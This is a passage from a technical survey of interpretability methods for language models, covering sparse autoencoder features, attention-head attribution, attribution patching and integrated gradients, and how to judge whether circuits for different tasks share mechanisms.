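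They also read the ten features most attributable to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. This estimate is rough because ten features are a small sample and a person has to judge which are related. For head 10.2, they confirmed the finding without the SAE. Two of the head's uses appeared to be copying digits and completing web addresses, so they built a dataset for each and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 did the most damage on both datasets. The features suggest that 10.2 is another head that writes different things in different tasks.

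Features can also separate heads that look redundant. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 Small are both induction heads, but the top features of 5.1 were active mostly where at least two tokens in a row had matched an earlier passage. Kissane and colleagues tested this on random repeated sequences. Head 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on the token that induction would predict next when a single token matched, and more than 0.7 when the match was longer. Head 5.5 already put about 0.7 there after one match. In real text with longer matches, they then replaced the earlier of the matching tokens. The attention of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of head 5.5 was still 0.43.

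### The position signal in the name circuit

Wang and colleagues found that part of the signal in the indirect-object circuit concerns the position of the repeated name, but they did not establish how the model represents that position. It might be represented as the number of tokens from the start of the prompt, or as the distance between the name's two mentions.

Kissane and colleagues looked at the second mention of the repeated name, where induction heads write this signal. They replaced the output of layer 5 with its SAE features plus the SAE error, and set one feature at a time to zero. Zeroing any one of three features noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three were active on repeated words, but they differed in whether the word's first mention had come before or after "and". So in "John and Mary", the signal may identify John simply as the name before "and".

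The researchers tested this idea without the SAE. They ran the model on altered prompts and copied the resulting attention outputs in layers 5 and 6, at the second mention, into runs on the original prompts. One set of altered prompts had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. Another set changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

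This is strong evidence that the model doesn't count tokens or measure distance, since the first set changed both and did little harm. It is also evidence against the model merely recording which name came second, because the order of the names stays the same when "alongside" replaces "and". Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal depends solely on which side of "and" a name is on. That may be too strong, as 43% of the effect remained after the change of word. The model may treat "alongside" partly as a substitute for "and", or it may have another cue.

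This result matters for comparing tasks because the name circuit might share its inhibition heads with another task, but the heads could not use this signal there if that task had no pairs joined by "and". To find such a difference, the researchers needed both a labeled feature and prompts designed to test the label.

### Finding circuit heads from discrete codes

Kissane and colleagues started from a known circuit, whereas O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used an SAE to find which heads belong to a circuit. For each task, they wrote 250 positive examples, which a model can complete correctly, and 250 negative ones, which look similar but have no right answer. In the name task, a negative example has a third person as the giver, so neither of the first two names is ruled out.

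The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on all the examples, save the output of every head, and average it over the token positions.
2. Train a small SAE on the outputs from only ten examples. It has 200 features, fewer than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, so it has to compress.
3. Replace each head's output on each example with a code, which is the number of its most active feature.
4. For each head, count the codes that occur only in positive examples.
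5. Convert the counts into scores that sum to one, and select the heads whose scores exceed a threshold.

Suppose a head has codes 7, 12 and 40 on the positive examples and 9 and 12 on the negative ones. Two codes, 7 and 40, appear only on the positive examples. The researchers optionally divide this count by the number of different codes the head has used, which gives a score of 2/4. A head with the same codes in both sets scores zero, even if the task depends on it. The score might therefore miss heads that detect names, since both kinds of example contain names.

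O'Neill and Bui compared the heads they selected with circuits other researchers had found for three tasks: the name task, choosing a year later than a given one, and completing the documentation of a Python function. They claim higher precision and recall than earlier methods. Precision is the share of selected heads that belong to the reference circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's heads that the method selects. Their main measure, the area under the ROC curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random head from the circuit scores higher than a random head from outside it. The table gives this area for O'Neill and Bui's method with the same settings on every task, and for three earlier methods with whichever of two kinds of ablation suited them better.

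| Task | Discrete codes | ACDC (removes connections by ablation) | Subnetwork probing (learns a mask) | HISP (uses gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.853 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| Later year | 0.832 | 0.783 | 0.811 | 0.631 |
| Documentation | 0.915 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.889 |

The codes do better on two of the tasks and slightly worse on the third. The process takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small, compared with hours for ACDC. The method also finds the heads that make the correct name less likely, which ACDC finds only at thresholds that also include many irrelevant heads.

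Precision is less impressive at any one threshold. At the threshold that best balances precision and recall, the method selects 40 heads for the name task, but the reference circuit has 26, so precision is at most 65%. For the later-year task, it selects 29 heads and the reference circuit has nine, so precision is at most 31%. Some of the extra heads may contribute to the tasks even though the reference circuits omit them. With all other heads corrupted, the 29 selected heads perform about as well as the full model on the later-year task, and slightly better than the nine reference heads.

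It is also unclear how much the SAE adds. O'Neill and Bui tried a simpler method that ranks heads by how much their average outputs differ between positive and negative examples. With ten examples it did worse than the codes, but with about 500 it reached 0.80 to 0.85 on the name and later-year tasks, close to the codes' results. On the documentation task, its results got worse with more examples.

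The codes are unlabeled, and the selection method doesn't test whether the model uses what they represent. The researchers trained a separate SAE on later-year prompts, and its features separated the centuries almost perfectly but the years only roughly, although the years determine the answer. A code like this can help locate a head without describing what the head contributes.

### When two methods agree

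Agreement between heads and features is easier to judge in a small model with a known task. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of about 19 million parameters to solve mazes and studied two of them, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Each maze is written as a list of pairs of connected cells, with a semicolon after each pair, followed by a start and a target. Stan learns a separate vector for each token position, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which build position into the attention calculation. Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

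In both models, first-layer heads attend from a semicolon to the two cells just before it, which would let them collect the connection between those cells at the semicolon. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads do this, and they divide the cells in a checkerboard pattern, with one head attending mainly to one colour and two to the other. All four of Terry's first-layer heads do it, but they divide the cells much less clearly.

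The researchers used the attention weights and the heads' matrices to calculate what Stan's three heads should write for each connection:

$$\sum_{h} \sum_{c} a_c^h\, W_{OV}^h\, t_c$$

Here c runs over the two cells, $t_c$ is a cell's embedding, and $a_c^h$ is the attention that head h gives it. They also trained an SAE on the residual stream after the first layer and used decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, to find the features that predict each connection. Terry has one feature for each connection, while Stan has a specific feature for each plus a generic one that appears with all of them. A second SAE trained on Stan showed the same pattern.

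In Stan, the calculated vectors closely matched the SAE features, but only after the researchers combined each specific feature with −0.6 times the generic one. They chose −0.6 because it gave the highest similarity, so the closeness of the match is partly due to that choice. But using the same number for every connection is unlikely to make each vector match its own feature by chance. In a second comparison, which did not need this adjustment, they replaced each head's output at a semicolon with its average from mazes without the connection and measured how the specific feature changed. The effects followed the same chessboard pattern.

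Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed. The mod-10 features and the linear probe came from the same vectors for the same numerals, so their agreement mainly rules out an accident of SAE training. In Stan, the first calculation used weights and attention patterns, while the SAE used only activations, with no information about heads. These methods could have disagreed more easily, so their match is better evidence that these heads build these features. Both still assume that a connection is a direction in the residual stream, and neither shows that later layers use it.

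Spies and colleagues edited the features and observed how the model's path changed. Activating the feature for a connection missing from the maze could make the model take a route through that connection, which worked in 35% of cases in Stan. Across the experiments, adding a connection worked better than removing one. Every removal failed in Stan, but those tests required mazes with more connections than its training mazes had, and Stan could not solve them even without an edit.

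The methods are harder to compare in Terry. Its SAE features are cleaner than Stan's, and activating them can redirect its path, but patching its heads changed the features with no clear pattern. Several heads may jointly handle each connection, and the MLP block in the same layer may also contribute, since the SAE takes its input from the residual stream after both. Terry's features have causal support without matching any simple division of labour among its heads, so failing to find such a match is weak evidence against a feature.

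## How do gradients find the features that matter for a task?

Kissane and colleagues could zero features one at a time because they were working on a single layer. Searching a whole model takes far more runs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. One covers the token embeddings, and each layer has three more, for its attention output, its MLP output and the residual stream. Each SAE has 32,768 features, for a total of about 620,000, any of which may matter at several token positions. Most are inactive on a given prompt, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which follows the same approach, still counts between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example whose activations differ between the clean and corrupted inputs. Patching them individually would take one run per feature. Attribution patching estimates all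 their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

### One gradient for every feature

Marks and colleagues start from the clean run and insert corrupted values, so a feature's score measures what the model loses without its clean value. Let m be the metric and a the activation of one feature. The exact effect is

$$\text{IE}(a) = m(\text{clean run with } a = a_{\text{corr}}) - m(\text{clean run})$$

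If a changes only slightly, m changes in proportion to its slope at the starting point. Attribution patching assumes that this slope holds all the way to the corrupted value:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose a "plural subject" feature has an activation of 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. Replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one would then change the logit difference by an estimated 0.4 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −0.6.

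The method takes little compute because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the slope for every activation in one pass. It starts from m and applies the chain rule backwards through the network. A feature's slope is the gradient at the activation vector x projected onto the feature's direction, $\nabla_x m \cdot f_i$, because raising the feature slightly moves x along $f_i$.

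As with exact patching, a feature with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the task depends on it.

### Averaging the slope along the path

The estimate fails when the slope changes between the two values. Suppose the metric is m = ReLU(a − 1) and a feature's activation a moves from 0 to 3. The slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change and the feature looks irrelevant, but m rises from 0 to 2. When a moves from 3 to 0 instead, the slope at 3 is 1, so the estimate is −3, which overstates the feature's effect because m falls by only 2.

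Integrated gradients replace the slope at the start with the average slope along the way:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigl(a_{\text{clean}} + t\,(a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\bigr)\, dt$$

In the example, the slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest. The average slope is 2/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the true change of 2. In practice, a computer samples the slope at a few points, and Marks and colleagues use ten. With samples at 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3.0, seven of the ten lie above 1, where the slope is 1. The average of the sampled slopes is therefore 0.7, and the estimated change is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

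The path can also move many features together, in which case their scores add up to the total change. *SCALAR* (2025) describes this property and uses integrated gradients to score links between SAE features in small language models. But each score is then a share of a joint effect, which can differ from the effect of patching one feature. Suppose m = ab, and a and b rise together from 0 to 1. Each gets a score of 1/2. Raising a alone from the starting point has no effect, because b is still 0, while lowering a alone from the end point removes the whole effect, so neither patching result matches the score. Heimersheim and Nanda described this case, in which a component needs two correct inputs.

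Integrated gradients also take more compute. Each sample needs its own gradient, and features in different layers can't share a pass when one depends on the other, so the compute grows with both the number of samples and the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues could use this method because Pythia-70M is small.

### Building the circuit

The sparse feature circuits method has five steps:

1. At every point that has an SAE, rewrite the activation x as its features plus the SAE error.
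2. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save every feature activation and every error.
3. Score each feature and each error with integrated gradients.
4. Average the scores over examples and keep the nodes whose absolute score exceeds a threshold.
5. Score the edges between nodes in the same way and keep those above a second threshold.

The first step makes the features and the error separate variables, so that the software can compute a gradient for each. It doesn't change the model's output, because the terms still add up to x. In these SAEs the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. Keeping the error as a node means the circuit includes information the dictionary missed, such as the month in the earlier worked example, and the researcher can see from the error's score how much that information contributes to the behaviour.

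If the software computes the error as $x - \hat{x}$ and differentiates through it, raising a feature raises $\hat{x}$ and lowers the error by the same amount. Their sum doesn't change, so every feature's gradient is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore hold the error constant when they differentiate with respect to a feature. They then pass the gradient at $x$ straight back to earlier layers, as though the SAE weren't there.

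An edge runs from an upstream node u to a downstream node d. Its score multiplies the change in u by the slope of d with respect to u and the slope of m with respect to d:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

If u falls by 1.5, d changes by 0.2 per unit of u, and m changes by 0.5 per unit of d, the edge from u to d scores −1.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.15. When u and d are in the residual stream at neighbouring layers, u can also affect d through the attention heads or MLP block between them. These indirect paths have their own edges, so the method subtracts their contribution from the direct edge.

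When all the prompts follow one template, each position has the same role in every prompt, so Marks and colleagues treat a feature at two positions as two nodes. Otherwise they add up a feature's scores over positions before averaging over examples. When two tasks use different templates, one feature may have the same role at the fourth token of one and the seventh of the other, and a count of shared nodes would miss it unless the researcher first matched the positions. Averaging can also hide features, since a feature that helps on half the examples and hurts on the other half may score close to zero.

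### How much of the behaviour a circuit explains

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement in four sentence structures, with corrupted prompts that changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse. Because gradients had selected the nodes, they needed a separate test of the circuit. They kept the circuit C, replaced everything outside it with average activations, and measured faithfulness on new examples:

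$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m(M) is the full model's score, and m(∅) is its score with every node set to its average value. If these scores are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit scores 2.25, faithfulness is one half. Completeness is measured by the same ratio for everything outside the circuit. It should be close to zero, since any remaining performance must come from parts that the circuit left out.

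In a circuit of features, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Ablating a few features eliminated the model's performance, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

These numbers make the features look somewhat better than they are. The researchers measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier layers mostly handle particular words, which differ between the discovery and test examples. Each SAE error also counts as one node although it is a whole vector, and removing the residual-stream errors severely damaged performance. Faithfulness also trades off against readability. For one of the structures, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand. The remaining 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

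Later work found circuits of MLP neurons about as small as those made of SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work took its "neurons" from the output of the MLP block, after the block has mixed its hidden units together. The paper instead uses the hidden units themselves. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, these gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the output coordinates did, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. A different way of computing gradients, called RelP, closed the remaining gap. RelP treats attention weights, normalisation and the MLP's gates as constants during the backward pass, and needs one such pass instead of ten. With it, about 200 hidden neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. On SAE features, *RelP* (2025) reports that the method finds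 agreement circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients.

Small circuit size alone is therefore no longer a reason to prefer SAE features, and neurons have the advantage of leaving no error term. The better reason to use features is that people can interpret them. In Marks and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated the interpretability of features from an agreement circuit at 62.3 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for random features and 30.2 for neurons from a circuit. But these were the older kind of neuron, so the ratings don't show how interpretable the hidden units are.

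Marks and colleagues also tested whether feature labels were accurate enough to act on. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession, many because they concerned gender. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5% and reduced how often the classifier's predictions matched gender from 87.4% to 54.0%. Selecting 55 features by their measured effect on gender prediction, which requires balanced data, gave the same accuracy. The researchers abandoned the same exercise with neurons because they could interpret almost none.

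The method can also separate mechanisms that produce the same answer. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped text by how Pythia-70M processed it and found a circuit for each group. In one group, the model had to predict the next number in a series. The circuit for this group contained general succession features and narrow induction features for patterns such as "A3 … A". The induction features copy information from the 3 so that a succession feature can promote 4. Part of the circuit therefore depends on the format of the text, even though all the examples involve counting up.

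### From a feature back to attention heads

The metric in these formulas can be any number the model computes, including the strength of a feature. The gradient then runs from the feature back to the heads that affect it. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* on language models that also take images as input. They had found SAE features tied to spatial relations such as "above" and "left of". For a feature with direction f in layer L, they used the projection $x_L \cdot f$ as the metric and scored the heads in earlier layers. The clean input was an image with a question. The corrupted input kept the question but replaced each part of the image with an average vector, so the scores pick out heads that respond to what the image shows.

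Kissane and colleagues' direct feature attribution divides a feature exactly among the heads of its own layer, but it treats the attention weights as fixed. A gradient can go back through several layers and include changes in attention, but it only gives an estimate. Batra and colleagues computed each score twice, once with the slope from the clean run and once with the slope from the corrupted run, and both versions mostly ranked the same heads highest. This is a useful check, because the two slopes would have differed in the ReLU example, but it would miss a response that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

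Some of the top heads recurred across related spatial relations. Head 13.1, for example, attended to the relevant parts of the picture in several questions about things being "on top of" others, but showed no such pattern for unrelated questions. The lowest-ranked heads did not attend to the relevant parts. This evidence comes from example attention maps, so it suggests that these features share a source but doesn't establish how often this happens. A head that drives two features may also write something different for each, as earlier cases of shared heads showed.

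### Where the error comes from

Marks and colleagues compared their estimates with exact patching. Attribution patching was accurate for most SAE features and errors, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients estimated those effects much more accurately.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, explain why errors arise. If δ is the change in an activation, the part that a straight line misses is mostly

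$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where H contains the second derivatives of the metric, which describe how its slope changes. For m = a², with a moving from 1 to 2, the slope at the start is 2 and the first estimate is 2. The true change is 3. The second derivative is also 2, so the extra term is 1 and makes up the difference exactly.

The curvature that matters comes from everything after the patched component. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang found that this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and nearly uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. A feature's score can therefore be accurate in one task and inaccurate in another, if the rest of the model processes the feature differently.

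Computing the extra term corrects the estimate and takes one more backward pass. When δ is large, the correction can overshoot, so a second version divides the change into several steps and corrects the estimate for each one. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
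|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |

Integrated gradients required too much compute for Llama because Zhang and Wang followed a separate path for each head, which would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. The error in the factual recall row is harder to explain, since an exact path average should leave none. Either ten points were far too few for that task or the estimates differed from patching in some other way. On such a task, even a corrected score only roughly indicates a component's importance.

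Errors of this size can change which components enter a circuit. Exact patching ranked head 4.11 of GPT-2 seventh on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. To find such cases without patching every component, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the extra term by the size of the first estimate. In the a² example this ratio is 1/2. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of those were false alarms.

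*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes another method, which patches a few components exactly and uses their errors to adjust the scores of the rest. It does this because a few components carry most of attribution patching's error, and each component's error is similar across prompts from the same task. Because the errors are consistent, averaging over more prompts won't remove them. If attribution patching keeps missing a component in one of two tasks, the circuits will seem to differ at that component however many examples the researcher adds.

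### When small changes switch features on and off

Gradient estimates for SAE features have a source of error that estimates for heads and neurons don't. A TopK SAE keeps only the K highest-scoring features, so a tiny change can replace one feature with another. Suppose K is 2 and three features have scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.48. An intervention in the previous layer lowers the second score to 0.47 and raises the third to 0.49. The second feature's activation drops from 0.50 to 0, and the third's jumps from 0 to 0.49. A gradient taken before the intervention predicts that the second activation will fall by 0.03 and the third will stay at 0.

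Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how common this is on five pairs of TopK SAEs from neighbouring layers of Pythia models. Zeroing one feature changed which features the next SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations. This affects the edges of feature circuits and of attribution graphs, which trace how active features influence one another on a single prompt. The problem was much smaller for ReLU SAEs, the type that Marks and colleagues used, because a feature near the cut-off is also near zero. In these SAEs, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change.

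To fix this, Li adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including the inactive ones, and then selects the top K again. On one Pythia-70M pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But although the new method predicted the features more accurately, it predicted the effect on subject-verb agreement less accurately than the old one when Li converted the predicted features back into an activation and ran the rest of the model on it. The features that entered and left the top K implied a larger change than the one that occurred in the model.

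### Features that are active and features that are used

A feature's activity can correlate with a behaviour without affecting it, so the correlations that researchers often use instead of interventions can be misleading. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but the later layers respond only to the second. Both predict the output perfectly, but ablating the first doesn't change the output.

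In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ablated single features in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on eleven tasks. They compared the real effects with two predictions, one from gradients and one from a linear probe fitted to the feature's activity. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the right direction in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe scored low partly because it read only the last token and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. In three of the four models, about 30 to 37% of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect, but the probe predicted an effect at or near zero. Almost all of these features were never active at the last token.

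The choice of features changed as well. In one example, which Guo and colleagues chose afterwards, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical importance test had ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%, and the gradient had closely predicted both results. Gradient estimates are less accurate for large changes, however. When the researchers pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the real effect of most features differed from the estimate by more than half.

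So a feature that is active in two related tasks is only a candidate for a shared mechanism, because it may affect the answer in one task but not in the other.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, nevertheless return to correlations because they are cheap. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts the features of a later layer from those of an earlier one by linear regression, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero:

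$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \lVert Z_{\text{later}} - A^{\top} Z_{\text{earlier}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

The remaining weights become the edges. The method needs only forward passes, not corrupted prompts or gradients. On 17 tasks in small transformers whose circuits are known, its circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for a method based on integrated gradients and 3.61 for ordinary attribution patching. It took 16 seconds per task, while the other two took 49 and 34 seconds, respectively.

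Those tests used the models' own components. When applied to SAE features from GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso traced a "-self" feature, active on words such as "himself", through several layers. But it also linked a "hunger or thirst" feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues think this link is spurious and probably arose because the two features often occur in the same sentences. They warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. The method is better suited to shortlisting features for a researcher to test by patching.

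## When does overlap between tasks mean a shared mechanism?

After scoring every unit for two tasks, a researcher can count the units that rank highly for both. Merullo and colleagues found a 78% overlap this way between the name task and Colored Objects, and took this as a sign that GPT-2 Medium reuses a mechanism. But two circuits can also overlap because the model needs certain parts to process any text, or because the scoring method gives certain parts high scores whatever the task. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani designed the experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* to distinguish these explanations.

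They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, the name task, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a benchmark of science exam questions. Their five models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, have between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. They scored units with both RelP and EAP-IG, a form of integrated gradients with five sample points.

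### Measuring recurrence and damage

Li and Subramani start from single prompts. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they keep the top K% of units as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The lists differ from one example to the next, so the task circuit contains only the units that recur in at least a share P of them:

$$S_P = \{\,c : c \in C_i \text{ for at least a share } P \text{ of the examples}\,\}$$

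Their main results use K = 10% and P = 50%. To see how well the task circuit represents the individual examples, they calculate how much of each example's circuit it covers and take the average:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose four examples have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, e} and {a, f, g}. At P = 50%, the task circuit is {a, b}. It covers two thirds of each of the first three circuits and one third of the last, so Reuse@50% is 0.58. At P = 100%, the task circuit is only {a}, and reuse falls to 0.33.

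Reuse can be high even when the model can't do the task. Li and Subramani measured reuse in a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, at ten training checkpoints. Reuse at P = 95% was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task, while accuracy on four of the six tasks was still near chance.

A causal test is therefore needed as well. Li and Subramani set every unit in the task circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples. Since removing anything from a model may do harm, they repeat the test with a control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks:

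$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control ablated}) - \text{acc}(S_P \text{ ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

If accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 70% without the control set and 30% without the task circuit, necessity is 0.5.

A circuit can pass this test simply by containing parts that every task needs, so the specificity gap compares task circuits with one another. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task A loses when the experimenter ablates the circuit of task B. With T tasks in all,

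$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If ablating A's own circuit lowers A's score by 50 points and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 48 on average, the gap is 2 and the circuit is hardly specific to A. But a large gap doesn't rule out sharing. Suppose A and B share a mechanism that four other tasks don't use. Ablating the circuit for either A or B lowers A's score by 60 points, and ablating any of the other four lowers it by 10. The average over the five other circuits is 20, so the gap is 40. The sharing between A and B is visible only in the individual values of $\Delta_A^B$.

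### How much overlap chance produces

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of units in both circuits by the number in at least one of them. If each circuit is a random share p of all units, their intersection is about $p^2$ of the total and their union about $2p - p^2$. The expected index is therefore roughly

$$J \approx \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

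Two random subsets, each containing 10% of the units, would have an intersection over union of about 0.05 (0.1/1.9). An overlap of 0.6 is much higher, but this baseline assumes that every unit was equally likely to be chosen.

That assumption fails badly in Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. The addition circuit that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG consists of 24 MLP blocks and no heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, even if the blocks are chosen at random. The observed overlaps between tasks in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. A method that always selected MLP blocks, but chose among them at random, would produce much of that range.

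A dictionary of features can cause the same problem. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, trained an SAE on the vectors that two models sent each other while working on nine benchmarks. The sets of features active on any two benchmarks had an average Jaccard index of 0.906. But only 50 of the 4,096 features were ever active, and a feature counted for a benchmark if it was active in any of that benchmark's many messages. Random sets of 48 features would have an expected index of about 0.92 if drawn from those 50, but less than 0.01 if drawn from the whole dictionary. Wu and Zhu warn that this saturation may have inflated their figure and call for comparisons with random sets of matching size.

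Without a baseline, a researcher may also dismiss an overlap that is larger than chance. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, reports an overlap of 12 to 18% between families of spatial tasks and concludes that they rely on largely distinct features. But only 3 to 5% of all features were spatially selective, and random sets of that size would have a Jaccard index below 0.03. If the reported overlap is a Jaccard index, it is at least four times what chance would give.

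A difference in circuit size also limits how high the Jaccard index can be. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani's neuron circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons, and the one for the colour question has about 6,900. Even if the larger circuit contained every neuron in the smaller one, the index would be only 0.025. On average, the ARC Challenge circuit shares 63 neurons with another task's circuit, compared with about two for random sets of the same sizes. Much of that average comes from ARC Easy, but even if the ARC Easy circuit contained all of the ARC Challenge neurons, the other four circuits would still have to share an average of about 35 with ARC Challenge. So these circuits overlap far more than expected by chance, even though their Jaccard index is close to zero.

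When two tasks share more units than expected by chance, the cause could be a mechanism particular to those tasks, or it could be that some neurons matter for almost every prompt. Only a comparison with other tasks can distinguish these explanations.

### Components recur, neurons are specific

The table gives the results for all six tasks and five models, at K = 10% and P = 50%.

| Units | Scoring method | Median Reuse@50% | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
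|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits recur from one example to the next, but under EAP-IG, performance on a task drops about as much when another task's circuit is ablated as when its own is. Under RelP, the gap between the two drops is 5.4 points, but almost all of it comes from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron circuits are far more task-specific, but the neurons that recur across examples make up only a small fraction of any one example's circuit. This contrast between component and neuron circuits remained when Li and Subramani ablated with averages instead of zeros.

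The overlaps between circuits fit these results. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Neuron circuits barely overlapped by this measure, except those for the two ARC sets, which had an index of 0.35 to 0.56. For the same task, the two scoring methods gave component circuits with an index of only 0.23. Changing the method therefore reduced the overlap between component circuits more than changing the task did, so an overlap figure means little unless the same method produced both circuits.

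The shared components might still be general and the rest task-specific. To test this, Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into a shared core and the parts exclusive to each task, counting only components that were in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive parts mostly harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was again the exception, since ablating its exclusive parts removed 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

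A weakness of the specificity gap is that it doesn't correct for circuit size. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the ARC Challenge circuit of about 170 neurons damaged performance on that task more than removing the other tasks' circuits did, although those averaged about 2,600 neurons. This is strong evidence of specificity. The colour question has the largest circuit, so some of its gap may be due to the number of neurons removed. The mean gap under EAP-IG also fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when each example's circuit included the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%.

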